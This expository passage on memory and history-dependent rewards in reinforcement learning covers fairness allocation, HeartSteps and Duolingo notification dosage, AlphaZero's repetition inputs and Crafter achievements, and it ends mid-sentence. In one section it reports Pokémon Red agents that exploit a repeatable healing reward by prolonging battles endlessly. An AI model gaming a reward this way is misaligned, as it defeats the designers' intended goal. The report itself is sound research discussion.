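
- Full stores every customer's count.
- Min subtracts the smallest count from all of them.
- Reset stores the counts but sets them all to zero whenever they are equal.
- The recurrent network has no explicit counts and has to learn its own summary of the past.
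- FairQCM stores the same counts as Full and adds the invented experiences.

A hand-written turn-taking program and a random one served as reference points. Over ten runs, FairQCM reached higher fairness scores than the other learning agents, and it wasted few doughnuts near the end of training. The recurrent network beat some of the agents with explicit memories and learned to avoid waste faster. Alamdari and colleagues suggest this is because it focuses on the recent past. The paper reports these results as learning curves rather than final scores. For scale, a perfectly even rotation with no waste would score about 1,104 in total over the 100 steps, and giving every doughnut to one customer would score about 368.

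The formula for W puts Min and Reset at a disadvantage. Min represents the counts (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (9, 8, 8, 8, 8) identically, but W is 0.69 for the first and 11.1 for the second. The differences between counts show who is furthest behind, which is most of what the server needs to know, but they are not enough to predict the reward.

The comparison between Full and FairQCM is cleaner, since both store the same counts. However, FairQCM learned from batches of 2,048 experiences and Full from batches of 64. The results therefore show that FairQCM needs to hand out fewer real doughnuts to learn, but not that it needs less computing. In a smaller shop with three customers and 12 doughnuts, where the agents used tables instead of neural networks, FairQCM again learned faster and scored higher.

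The other environment was a bank that grants one loan per step for 40 steps. It has four possible applicants, two in group A and two in group B, and each applies with probability 0.9 at any step. An applicant's credit score is the probability of repayment, which starts at 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B. Repayment earns the bank 1 and raises the score by 0.1, while default costs the bank 1 and lowers the score by 0.1. The reward at each step is the negative of the absolute difference between the two groups' loan counts. The bank also loses 40 for lending to somebody who did not apply, and 400 if its final profit margin is below 10%.

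Here the fairness reward depends only on the gap between the groups, so Min's memory omits nothing relevant to it. FairQCM used the same memory, generated up to ten other gaps at each step, and again had the best fairness scores. The recurrent network again did better than some of the other agents. All the agents met the profit target, which may not have been very demanding. At the initial credit scores, a loan to group A breaks even on average and a loan to group B earns 0.8, so a bank that alternates between the groups earns 0.4 per loan. In another version with random changes to credit scores, FairQCM also learned faster than the agents it was compared with.

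These experiments support using invented experiences to speed up learning in small problems. They all scored fairness at every step, so they do not test how well agents learn when fairness is checked monthly or only when some condition is met. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they tried few measures of fairness and that practical uses would require working with experts in each field.

### When the counts keep growing

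The number of possible count combinations rises quickly with the number of people and doughnuts.

| People | Up to 24 doughnuts | Up to 100 doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,925 | 176,851 |
| 5 | 118,755 | about 97 million |
| 10 | about 131 million | about 47 trillion |

Storing ten counts is easy for a computer, but an agent will never visit most of the possible combinations of counts. It has to generalise from the ones it has seen. A neural network can do this to some extent because similar counts give it similar inputs.

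Capping the counts limits the number of combinations but loses information. With a cap of 10, counts of (14, 10, 10) look the same as (10, 10, 10), so the server cannot tell that the first child is four doughnuts ahead and may well serve that child next. Capping the differences keeps track of small gaps indefinitely, but a child who returns after a long absence may be further behind than the cap lets the memory record. Reset keeps the numbers small only if the counts become equal from time to time, which absences can prevent.

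Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, tested how growing exact totals affect learning. At each step, their agent gave two items to two of ten people. Each person's benefit from an item varied at random, and two people consistently benefited more than most of the others. An agent that ignored the past kept choosing those two. The researchers compared exact totals with totals that fade over time, which stay below a fixed limit however long the episode. They trained each agent for a million steps, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and judged every agent by the true totals.

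The agent with exact totals learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it did no better than the agent with no memory, while agents with fading totals still learned. Reducing each total by 1% per step worked well both for Nash welfare and for a measure based only on the worst-off person.

Kumar and Yeoh's experiment supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that exact totals make learning intractable over long periods. A million steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, and they note that some of the poorly performing agents seemed to be catching up by the end of training. The reward also changed along with the memory. It was based largely on the increase in the fairness score, which shrinks as the totals grow under Nash welfare with exact totals. A person's thousandth doughnut adds only about 0.001 to W, so the agent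 receives very little information about whom to serve late in a long episode.

Fading totals also change what counts as fair. In another of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob joins. If each step brings one doughnut, a server that equalises exact totals will give Bob the next ten. They say this could be unfair to Alice, who received her share when Bob was not there. But they consider exact totals especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where part of the purpose is to correct old inequalities.

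## Phone notifications: when the last message weakens the next

A fading total like Kumar and Yeoh's can also record how often an app has interrupted someone. HeartSteps, a phone app developed by health researchers, suggests short walks at certain times of day. Duolingo, a language-learning app, sends daily reminders to practise. In both apps, a message tends to work less well if the person has recently received similar ones.

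The reward in HeartSteps depends only on how much the person walks after a suggestion, so a walk of 500 steps earns the same amount whatever came before it. Past messages matter because they change how likely the next suggestion is to produce a walk. The fifth suggestion of the day can therefore be worth less than the first, even though nobody wrote a rule to that effect. The person's weariness is a hidden part of the state, so the designer has to guess which summary of past messages tracks it, then check the guess against data. The household's designer didn't have to guess, having written the rule about early deliveries and so knowing exactly which past events mattered.

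### Dosage in HeartSteps

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm for the app's second version, built for a 90-day trial with people who have mildly raised blood pressure. Each participant wears a Fitbit and picks five times of day, about two and a half hours apart. At each of these decision times, the algorithm sends either a walking suggestion or nothing. The algorithm's state has three parts.

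- Availability is a flag that says whether the app may send a suggestion at all.
- Context covers the person's location, the temperature, recent step counts and similar facts about the moment.
- Dosage summarises how many messages the person has recently had.

The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This keeps a few long walks from dominating what the algorithm learns.

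Dosage starts at 0. At each decision time, the app multiplies the old value by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the previous decision time:

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95Xₜ + (1 if the app sent a suggestion, otherwise 0).

The app sends a second kind of message, asking people to get up when they have been sitting, and these messages count too.

A single suggestion loses half its weight after ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 decision times, or 2.7 days. If the app sends something at every decision time, dosage rises towards 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, where the 5% loss cancels the added 1.

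| Time | What remains of one suggestion | Dosage after constant sending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.77 | 4.5 |
| 3 days | 0.46 | 10.7 |
| 7 days | 0.17 | 16.7 |
| 14 days | 0.03 | 19.4 |

The rate of 0.95 came from the first HeartSteps study, in which 37 sedentary adults used the app for 42 days. The app sent suggestions at random, with a probability of 0.3 at each decision time. This makes the data unusually informative, because chance determined the dosage, rather than the person's motivation that week. Liao and colleagues found that a higher recent dosage appeared to go with a smaller immediate effect and lower later rewards. They tried several fading rates, found that dosage significantly influenced the response when the fading was relatively slow, and chose 0.95.

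The first study provides less evidence about heavy messaging. At a sending probability of 0.3, dosage averages at most 6 and seldom exceeds 10. The second version may send with a probability of up to 0.8, and dosage can then average nearly 17 when the other messages are included. The algorithm initially has to extrapolate to dosages that high.

### What one more suggestion costs

The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a probability distribution over each unknown quantity and updates it as data arrive. Here the unknown quantity is the immediate effect of a suggestion, meaning the difference in expected reward between sending one and sending nothing. Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a suggestion with a probability equal to the current probability that this effect is above zero. HeartSteps replaces zero with a threshold η(x), the estimated future cost of sending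 at dosage x:

η(x) = γ × [H(x, nothing) − H(x, suggestion)].

H is the expected discounted total of later rewards and γ is the discount factor. The algorithm calculates H using a deliberately crude MDP in which context and availability are drawn afresh each time and only dosage carries over. A suggestion can therefore affect the future only by raising dosage. Each night, the algorithm re-estimates H from the participant's own data and blends the result with an estimate from the first study.

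A simplified case shows how the cost arises. Suppose each unit of dosage lowers the reward at every later decision time by c, whatever the app does then. If the app sends a walking suggestion, the next dosage is 0.95x + 1. If it does not, there is still a 20% chance that a sitting message adds 1, so the next dosage is 0.95x + 0.2 on average. The difference of 0.8 then fades by 5% per step. With γ = 0.9, the future cost is

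0.8c × (0.9 + 0.9² × 0.95 + 0.9³ × 0.95² + …) = 0.72c/(1 − 0.855) ≈ 5c.

If c is 0.01, or about 1% fewer steps per unit of dosage, a suggestion has to raise the reward by about 0.05 to be worth sending. Suppose the algorithm estimates the immediate effect at 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The probability that the effect is above zero is then 84%, but the probability that it is above 0.05 is 69%. The memory therefore makes the app somewhat less likely to send a suggestion.

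Dosage is also used to estimate the immediate effect, along with location, engagement with the app and how much the person's activity varies at that time of day. A high dosage can therefore reduce sending both because the expected immediate benefit is smaller and because of the negative effect later.

This penalty depends heavily on the discount factor. If all later decision times counted equally, the total in the example would be 0.8c × 20 = 16c, or 0.16, and the suggestion would no longer be worthwhile. Liao and colleagues accept a shorter horizon because looking further ahead makes the estimates noisier, which is a serious problem for an app that learns from five decisions a day. In their simulations, they tried discount factors from 0 to 0.95, and 0.9 produced the highest total reward each time.

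If the phone's sensors indicate that the person may be driving, the availability flag removes the option of sending, however large the expected benefit. This is an action mask, and it depends on the present moment rather than on earlier messages. A high dosage doesn't rule out sending, so the person may still get a suggestion if the expected benefit is large enough.

The algorithm also keeps its sending probability between 0.1 and 0.8 whenever the person is available. This lets it keep learning and gives researchers data they can analyse afterwards, but it also limits how much the memory of earlier messages can affect sending. Even when dosage is high and suggestions seem useless, the app still sends one time in ten.

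### The simulation and the pilot

Liao and colleagues built simulated participants from the 37 people in the first study and compared their algorithm with an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit, which tries to maximise the immediate reward and ignores any effect on later decisions. Over a simulated 90 days, their algorithm earned a higher total reward for 29 of the 37. On average, its total was about 30 higher over 450 decision times, or roughly 7% more steps per half-hour window.

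This result doesn't isolate the benefit of tracking past messages, because both algorithms received the same features, including dosage, and could learn that suggestions work less well after many messages. The new algorithm differed from the bandit in two ways, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. It accounted for how a message sent now would weaken later ones, and it used action-centring, a statistical correction that protects its estimate of a suggestion's effect from errors in predicting how much the person would have walked anyway.

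The choice of discount factor gives some indirect evidence about the memory alone. Setting γ = 0 removes the future cost and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. In all three rounds of tuning, 0.9 performed better than 0, so the cost term helped, though Liao and colleagues do not report by how much. However, the simulated people responded to past messages only through a dosage that faded at exactly 0.95. The simulation could therefore show that the algorithm uses dosage well when dosage is the right memory, but not that it is the right memory for real people.

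The pilot of the second version had eight participants with enough data to examine. In the half hour after each decision time, they took 125 more steps on average than in their first week, when the app sent no suggestions. Seven walked more and one walked less. The pilot had no comparison group, so the increase could also have come from the app's other features, the season or the participants' wish to do well in a study.

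Results from two participants showed weaknesses in the design. One didn't respond to the suggestions, and the estimated effect fell below zero, yet the app kept sending them with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The other responded strongly at first. That response began to weaken around 10 July, but the sending probability did not start to fall until about 16 July.

For the second participant, Liao and colleagues also calculated what the sending probabilities would have been with the future cost set to zero. The actual probabilities were lower, so the memory term had the intended effect, but the difference was smaller than the researchers wanted. This comparison is the most direct evidence of the memory term's effect in the field. It covers the app's decisions for one person and does not show whether that person walked more as a result.

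The full trial used a revised rule for turning the estimates into a sending probability. The probability stays at 0.2 until the chance that a suggestion's benefit outweighs its burden passes 50%, and then rises to a maximum of 0.8. This reduces messages to people who do not respond, but the minimum of 0.2 is still fairly high. Someone who is always available and never benefits would have an average dosage of about 7, including the sitting messages.

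### Did HeartSteps learn anything about its users?

An algorithm that experiments at random can appear to have learned something about a person when the pattern is due to chance. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Did we personalize?*, using 90 days of data from each of 91 HeartSteps users. They called a user "interesting" if the algorithm's forecast of a suggestion's benefit, after subtracting its negative effect on the future, was positive at least 90% of the time or at most 10%.

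Of the 63 users with enough reliable data, 18 were interesting. To estimate how many to expect by chance, Ghosh and colleagues simulated the whole trial 500 times, using the same algorithm and the users' recorded circumstances but giving suggestions no immediate effect. They recalculated dosage in each run because it depends on what the app sends. About 20% of the simulated trials produced at least 18 interesting users, so the total on its own is weak evidence of learning.

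The direction of the forecasts is more informative. In the real trial, forecasts were almost always positive for 17 of the 18 users and almost always negative for the other one. Every one of the 500 simulations had fewer users in the first group and more in the second. The researchers also examined the 18 users individually and found 13 whose pattern would rarely arise by chance and 5 whose pattern easily could.

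They also asked whether the algorithm had learned to treat people differently according to their circumstances.

| Feature | Users who appeared to be treated differently | More than chance would produce? |
|---|---|---|
| How variable their activity was at that time of day | 39 of 60 | Yes |
| Whether they were at home or work | 7 of 12 | Yes |
| How much they had used the app | 4 of 43 | No |

The result for app use surprised the design team, who had included this feature because they thought it would matter. Ghosh and colleagues suggest redefining the feature.

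The study did not include dosage among the features it tested. It therefore supports the claim that HeartSteps learned something about many of its users, but it does not show that the algorithm's memory of past messages contributed. It also assumes that the algorithm's model of the reward is correct and that the suggestions do not affect features such as location. Measuring the memory's contribution would require a trial in which the algorithm accounts for how a message weakens later ones for some participants but not for others.

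### Choosing a fresh reminder

Duolingo's algorithm chooses which of many pre-written reminders to send a learner on a given day. It counts a reminder as successful if the learner then completes a lesson, and Duolingo Research's published data record whether this happened within two hours.

Duolingo used to pick reminders at random. Its engineers analysed about 200 million of them, sent over roughly five weeks, and found that some worked much better than others and that the best one varied with the language. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* (2020) explains that they also suspected a novelty effect, in which a reminder is more persuasive when the learner has never seen it before. The data confirmed this. The random selection makes the finding more credible, because Duolingo was not choosing the keenest learners to receive fresh reminders.

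An ordinary bandit algorithm handles this badly. It finds the best reminder and then sends it again and again, while its novelty wears off. Yancey and Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, describe the solution that Duolingo adopted. The word "recovering" refers to a penalty for reminders that the learner has seen recently. The penalty fades along the same kind of forgetting curve that Duolingo uses to model how people forget words. A penalty of this shape can be written as

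adjusted score = s − c × 2^(−d/h),

where s is the reminder's usual score, d is the number of days since this learner last saw it, c is the size of the penalty just after it was sent, and h is the half-life in days.

An example with invented values shows how the penalty spaces out repetitions. Suppose c = 0.04 and h = 10, reminder A has a score of 0.05, and reminder B, which the learner has not seen before, has a score of 0.03. The day after the learner gets A, A's adjusted score is 0.05 − 0.037 = 0.013, so B is the better choice. After ten days, A's penalty has fallen to 0.02 and its adjusted score equals B's. If A's usual score were 0.08, the penalty would not prevent repetition, because A would stay ahead of B even when sent every day.

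A "sleeping" reminder is one that is temporarily unavailable. Some reminders make sense only on a Monday, and others only for a learner who has wagered on keeping up a streak of daily practice. The algorithm chooses only among reminders the learner is eligible for, so eligibility acts as another mask.

Eligibility also complicates the scoring. Learners with long streaks tend to practise regardless of which message they get, so a reminder reserved for them would look effective even if it did nothing. Duolingo therefore compares each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

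Yancey and Settles tested the algorithm on stored records and in live use. Random selection helps with tests on stored records because an analyst can pick out the cases in which the old system sent the reminder that the new one would have chosen. The novelty effect makes these tests less conclusive, because the new algorithm changes which reminders learners have recently seen, and old records seldom contain the same sequence. With ten equally likely reminders, random selection would match a week of the new algorithm's daily choices once in ten million times.

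The live test doesn't have this problem, because learners experience the sequences that the algorithm produces. Daily active users rose by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%, compared with what Yancey and Settles call a strong baseline. These percentages are small, but they apply to a very large number of people, and Duolingo credits the algorithm with helping tens of thousands of new learners return to their lessons.

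The live figures are for the whole algorithm, which learned which reminders work best as well as spacing them out, so they don't measure how much of the gain would remain without the recency penalty. The evidence for the penalty itself is the novelty effect in the 200 million earlier reminders. Given the amount of data, that evidence is better than what HeartSteps had for its dosage, but it supports a narrower claim. Duolingo showed that a repeated reminder loses some of its effect, but not that learners tire of daily reminders in general.

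### Planning when rewards recover

Duolingo's penalty affects today's choice, but a good plan should also account for how that choice affects next week's options. A strong reminder may be worth saving for a day when the learner needs it more. Researchers study this as the recovering rewards problem, in which each option loses value when the agent uses it and regains value between uses.

*Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) bases its solution on periodic schedules, which repeat each option at a fixed interval. The door robot's D, W, W is one such schedule. Finding a good schedule resembles packing a bag of limited size, because an option that returns every d days takes up 1/d of the days, and these shares cannot add up to more than 1. One reminder sent every two days and two others each sent every four days fill the calendar exactly, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

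A schedule may be impossible even when the shares add up to less than 1. If one reminder returns every two days and another every three, their shares add up to only five-sixths, but they will eventually fall on the same day. The paper's method therefore guarantees only a fraction of an upper bound on the best possible reward. The method also has to learn how fast each option recovers. Its total shortfall from the guaranteed fraction grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero.

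This guarantee requires each option's value to be a function of how long it has rested. People do not always behave this way. Somebody may want a break before watching a favourite film again, but find the next episode of a series less attractive after too long a gap.

### What one fading number leaves out

HeartSteps cannot distinguish between two histories with the same dosage. If the app sends a suggestion at one decision time, dosage at the next is 1. If it sends two in a row and then nothing for 13 decision times, dosage is also 1, to within 0.1%. After more than two and a half days without a suggestion, the second person might welcome one much more than someone who got one this afternoon.

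Dosage decays by 5% from one decision time to the next, however many hours separate them. The day's five decision times are two and a half hours apart and span about ten hours. Dosage therefore decays by the same 5% over the remaining fourteen hours, including the night's sleep, as it does between lunch and mid-afternoon.

Dosage also reflects almost nothing that happened weeks ago. A suggestion from two weeks ago has 3% of its original weight, so a person who has had constant messages for two weeks has nearly the same dosage as one who has had them for two months. In the first HeartSteps study, however, the effect of suggestions declined over the six weeks of the study. Representing a slow loss of interest would require a second, slower memory, or at least a record of how long the person has used the app.

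Every message adds the same amount to the dosage, whether the person enjoyed it, ignored it or found it irritating, and everyone is treated as recovering at the same rate. The algorithm learns how much each unit of dosage reduces a particular participant's response, but the 0.95 is fixed and comes from a different group. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists four HeartSteps deployments so far. The first was with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, the second and third with people with hypertension in the Northwest, and the fourth with people with obesity in the Southwest. The paper warns that people, technology and the relationships between variables can change from one deployment to the next.

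A fading number also implies that everybody eventually recovers if the app stays quiet long enough. Gazi and colleagues point out that badly delivered messages can lead people to remove an app. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, in *Is now a good time?*, mention a similar risk at Twitter, where too many notifications may cause users to switch them off. They used a simple model-based form of reinforcement learning to decide when to send a notification, and report that it improved user retention in a live experiment. Waiting another week does not help when somebody has deleted the app, so the message that drove them away does far more harm than one that only temporarily reduces their response.

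One remedy is to model engagement as a separate variable. Gazi and colleagues present an early causal diagram for the fifth HeartSteps deployment, in which each day's suggestions can affect both the person's engagement with the app and their commitment to being active. Commitment replaces the step count as the reward. A message could then do harm by making the person less engaged, even if it also produces a short walk. The diagram is a design assumption that the trial has not yet tested.

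Commitment is harder to observe than steps because the app has to survey the person. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study an agent that decides at each time step whether to send a survey, which reveals the person's hidden state, and then whether to send a suggestion. Surveys are also a burden and can make the person less responsive later.

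When the agent doesn't ask, it relies on a belief about the person's hidden state, much as Parac and Ardon's agent relied on a belief about the state of its reward machine. If somebody stops opening the app, for example, the agent considers it more likely that their commitment has fallen. A survey answer replaces this belief with the true current state. Gao and colleagues prove that this information can be worth more than the harm of asking. They also explain that the agent may never be able to stop asking, because the person's state keeps changing at random even after the agent has learned how it tends to change.

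As a memory, dosage is exact and needs no extra data, but it describes the app's behaviour and only indirectly the person's. The belief addresses this weakness by describing the person directly, though it requires more assumptions and more data. Gao and colleagues have to specify in advance how commitment changes and how it shows in behaviour, although their learning method is meant to tolerate some error in these models. With five decisions a day and users who may leave at any time, dosage can still be the better choice, provided somebody checks whether users recover at the rate it assumes.

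## Chess, Go and survival games: putting the past into the observation

The rules of chess and Go specify which past events count, whereas the designers of HeartSteps had to guess which past messages mattered. The designers of a chess or Go program only have to decide how to include the relevant events in its observation.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a program called AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) against itself. At the end of each game it received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The final board alone may not determine this reward, because whether a chess game is a draw can depend on positions from many moves earlier.

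### What a board diagram leaves out

Four rules of chess depend on the past.

- Castling moves the king and a rook together, and is legal only if neither has moved before. A king that has moved away and come back looks the same as one that never moved.
- An en passant capture takes a pawn that has just advanced two squares, and is legal only on the very next move.
- Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.
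- Under the threefold repetition rule, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time.

The third occurrence of a position counts even if the players made different moves in between. Under *Article 9* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, two positions are the same only if the pieces, the player to move and the possible moves all match, so identical diagrams with different castling rights are different positions. If neither player claims a draw, the game can continue until a position has occurred five times or each player has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero played by simpler rules, with an automatic draw after three occurrences or 50 such moves.

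Go bans repeated positions. Suppose Black captures a single white stone, and White could immediately capture the stone that Black used. This would restore the previous position, and the players could recapture forever, so White must play elsewhere first. The stones alone do not determine which moves are legal, because White might be free to capture at once if the same position had come about in another way. Some rule sets forbid only an immediate return to the previous position, while others forbid a return to any earlier one.

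### A rook ending with two values

White has a king on f7 and a rook on g1, Black has only a king on h8, and it is Black's turn. (Letters give the column and numbers give the row.) White is winning, because Black's only legal move is to h7, and White then gives checkmate by moving the rook to h1.

Suppose White misses the checkmate and moves the rook to g2 instead. Black's king goes back to h8, and White misses another checkmate on h2 by returning the rook to g1. This restores the original position after four half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player).

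| Half-move | The position occurs | Result for White with best play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | for the first time | +1 |
| 4 | for the second time | +1 |
| 8 | for the third time | 0, because Black claims a draw |

The diagram and the player to move are the same in all three rows. A network that receives only this information must give all three the same value, which will be wrong for either the first two rows or the last.

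### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero receive

AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that played only Go, receives 17 board-sized grids of numbers, called planes. Eight show the current player's stones in the current position and the seven before it, and another eight show the opponent's. Its designers included the earlier positions because the ban on repetition means the current stones do not fully determine the state. The last plane gives the colour of the player to move, which matters because White receives extra points for moving second.

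AlphaZero uses the same 17 planes for Go and 119 for chess.

| Chess input | Planes |
|---|---|
| Both players' pieces, by type, in the last eight positions | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| How often each of those positions has occurred | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| Castling rights | 4 |
| Moves without a capture or pawn move | 1 |
| Total moves so far | 1 |
| Colour of the player to move | 1 |

The repetition planes let AlphaZero detect a threefold repetition, which the eight positions alone cannot show. A position can recur after four half-moves at the earliest, since each player needs one move to leave it and another to return. Three occurrences therefore span at least nine positions. When the rook ending comes up for the third time, AlphaZero's window covers half-moves 1 to 8 and no longer includes the first occurrence, but the repetition planes still record the correct count.

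*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a later study of how the network learns, states that one position with its counters captures the state fully, and that adding a few earlier positions improves play only marginally. The claim about the state is not strictly true. At half-move 7 of the rook ending, White can either give checkmate or return the rook to g1. The current position has occurred twice, and so has the one with the rook on g1, so returning the rook would repeat that position a third time and allow a draw. If White's rook had first come to g2 from a2 instead of g1, and the players had then gone through the same moves, the position with the rook on g1 would have occurred only once by this point, and returning the rook would be harmless. The current position and its repetition count are identical in both games, and the move counters can be identical too if the games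 began differently.

The current position's count therefore fails one of the door example's conditions for a sufficient memory, because it does not determine the next position's count. A sufficient memory needs the count of every position that could still recur. In practice, this is a small problem for AlphaZero, because before each move it searches possible continuations and applies the exact rules to decide when a game has ended. The network's estimates can be wrong only about repetitions that the search does not reach.

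In Go, Silver and colleagues also set the probability of every illegal move to zero, so the program cannot make a forbidden repetition even if the earlier position has left its window. This does not work in chess, where repeating a position is legal and only changes the result.

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, plans with a learned model of the game, so its network has to predict draws without the exact rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that the researchers lengthened the chess history to 100 positions for this reason, but kept eight for Go and shogi. Positions from before the last capture or pawn move cannot recur, so 100 positions are enough if the game ends after 50 moves by each player without either. FIDE's automatic limit is 75 moves by each player, which would require 150 positions.

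### A chess network that receives one position

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without searching ahead. They trained networks to predict each move's chance of winning, using estimates by Stockfish, a leading chess engine, for positions from 10 million human games. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

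The network's input is a FEN, a standard one-line description of the current position. It includes castling rights, any possible en passant capture and a counter for the fifty-move rule, but no earlier positions. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that this technically makes the game non-Markovian. More training on the same data would not help the network account for repetition, because they removed duplicate positions and had Stockfish evaluate each one separately, so a position has the same target value however often it has occurred.

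Their workaround is to test for repetition outside the network. If the agent's next move would trigger threefold repetition, the program sets that move's winning chance to 50%. At half-move 7 of the rook ending, the network should estimate a winning chance of about 100% both for immediate checkmate and for returning the rook to g1, which would normally lead to checkmate a move later. The test lowers the second estimate to 50%, so the agent chooses immediate checkmate. It also lets the agent choose a draw when it is losing, because 50% is then higher than the estimate for any other move.

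The test for repetition covers only one move ahead. Ruoss and colleagues note that their agents still cannot plan to avoid being forced into a repetition. For example, an opponent might be able to give check at every move, leaving the king only two squares to move between. The agent detects the draw only when its own next move would complete it, which is too late to avoid the position.

The missing history causes another problem in positions that are clearly won. Several moves may have a predicted winning chance of almost 100%. Because the agent has no record of its previous moves, it may start one winning plan and then switch to another, and it sometimes fails to win. To prevent this, the program plays Stockfish's choice among the top five moves when they all score above 99% and Stockfish confirms this. The problem is that the agent needs memory to stick to a plan, like the agent that kept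 planning to start work tomorrow, and not that the reward for each move is wrong.

The largest network's rating fell to 2299 in a tournament against other programs. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that people tend to resign lost games, while programs play on and give the network more chances to drift. In the same tournament, AlphaZero's value network, used without search but with its usual eight positions and repetition counts, scored 1992. The corresponding network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, scored 2418. These ratings don't measure the effect of the missing history, because the networks also differ in size and training, and Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from comparisons between them.

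### Rewards that pay only once

In exploration games, designers often reward an event only the first time it happens. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen when a reward is repeatable. In Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game, the player explores a large world, catches creatures and uses them in battles. The researchers rewarded their agent every time its creatures regained health. Agents that started with a creature called Bulbasaur learned to prolong certain battles almost endlessly, because both sides could restore their own health. They healed about 399 times per episode on average, compared with 13 for agents that started with a different creature. The Bulbasaur agents never reached Cerulean City, home of the game's second major opponent, but without the healing reward they reached it in 26% of episodes.

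Rewarding an achievement only once removes the incentive to repeat it, but the agent then needs to know what it has already done. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a simplified survival game designed for research. The agent can unlock 22 achievements, such as drinking water, defeating a zombie or making a stone pickaxe. Each one earns a reward of +1 the first time in an episode and nothing after that.

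The agent receives only an image of its surroundings and its inventory. The environment counts achievements, but Hafner lists these counts among the information the agent "is forbidden to observe". Some achievements leave evidence in the inventory. An agent with an iron pickaxe must have collected wood, stone, coal and iron, and must have placed a table and a furnace. But the image does not show whether the agent has defeated a zombie. The reward is Markov in the environment's full state, which includes the achievement counts, but not in the image.

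Suppose an agent often meets zombies in scenes that look the same, and only one in ten of its victories is the first of an episode. A network that receives only the current image will learn to predict a reward of 0.1 for each victory, which is too low for the first, where the true reward is 1, and too high for the rest, where it is 0. For many achievements, this error probably does little harm, because the agent has to drink and collect wood repeatedly anyway, and an unnecessary repeat wastes only a few of its 10,000 steps. The error does more harm when the agent uses scarce materials to make a second copy of something that no longer earns a reward.

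*Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), a later paper on Crafter, describes the same observation, an image of the local map and the inventory. The environment still gave the agents no list of unlocked achievements.

Pleines and colleagues gave their Pokémon agent this kind of information directly. The agent earns a reward of 2 for each completed event, such as an important battle, and 0.005 for each location it visits for the first time in the episode. It receives the current screen, the two before it, flags for various game events, and a 48 × 48 map, centred on the player, that marks visited locations. The three screens cover only about a second of play, but the map can show that the agent visited a nearby place an hour ago. If the agent walks too far away, the mark disappears from the map until it returns.

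The visited-place map contains what the agent needs to predict the exploration reward for a nearby step. The researchers did not test the agent without the map or the event flags, so their experiments do not show how much either helped. When they removed the exploration reward, the agent visited about 35 locations and reached none of the milestones. With ten times the usual exploration reward, it explored constantly and beat the first major opponent in only 4% of episodes, compared with 99% normally.

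One result suggests that the flags and map were not enough. One quest requires three interactions in a fixed order, and leaving the house before the last one resets them. The event flags should show the agent's progress, but the standard agent finished the quest in only 11% of episodes, compared with 48% for a version with a recurrent network. The results varied widely across the five training runs, and the recurrent agent did worse on earlier parts of the game, so this is only weak evidence that the extra memory helped.

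*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) provides more direct evidence that agents can use a record of visited places. It gave agents a count of their visits to each location, then changed the counts so that only one location appeared unvisited. The trained agents headed for it. *PokeRL* (2026), another project on Pokémon Red, also combines the two kinds of input, with four recent screens as short-term memory and a map of visited places for each area as long-term memory.

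### How much history the door robot needs

A designer can show an agent the past as a window of recent frames or moves, a feature that summarises it, or the whole history. The game programs above use windows and summaries. The table compares all three forms for the household's rule, a longer version of that rule with one-second steps, and a rule that rewards only the robot's first delivery ever.

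| Input | Two waits between deliveries | An hour between deliveries | First delivery only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent actions | 2 | 3,599 | no fixed number is enough |
| Summary feature | counter with 3 values | counter with 3,600 values | one yes-or-no flag |
| Whole history | enough | enough | enough |

The window has to include actions because the robot's view of the door is the same whether it has just delivered or waited. Even a thousand stacked images would not show which it did. A similar problem arises for MuZero in Atari games, where an action may have no visible effect, so its network receives the last 32 actions as well as the last 32 frames. Board games do not need this because every move changes the board.

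Suppose the robot sees only its last action, which gives it no more information than a flag for "delivered on the last step". If it delivers at step 0 and waits at step 1, then at step 2 it sees only "wait". Its observation no longer shows the delivery, and a second delivery at this point would earn −1.

The best the robot can do is to wait after each delivery and then deliver with some probability q at each later step. Only a delivery at the first opportunity comes too soon, so each cycle earns 1 − 2q on average and lasts 1 + 1/q steps. The average reward per step is

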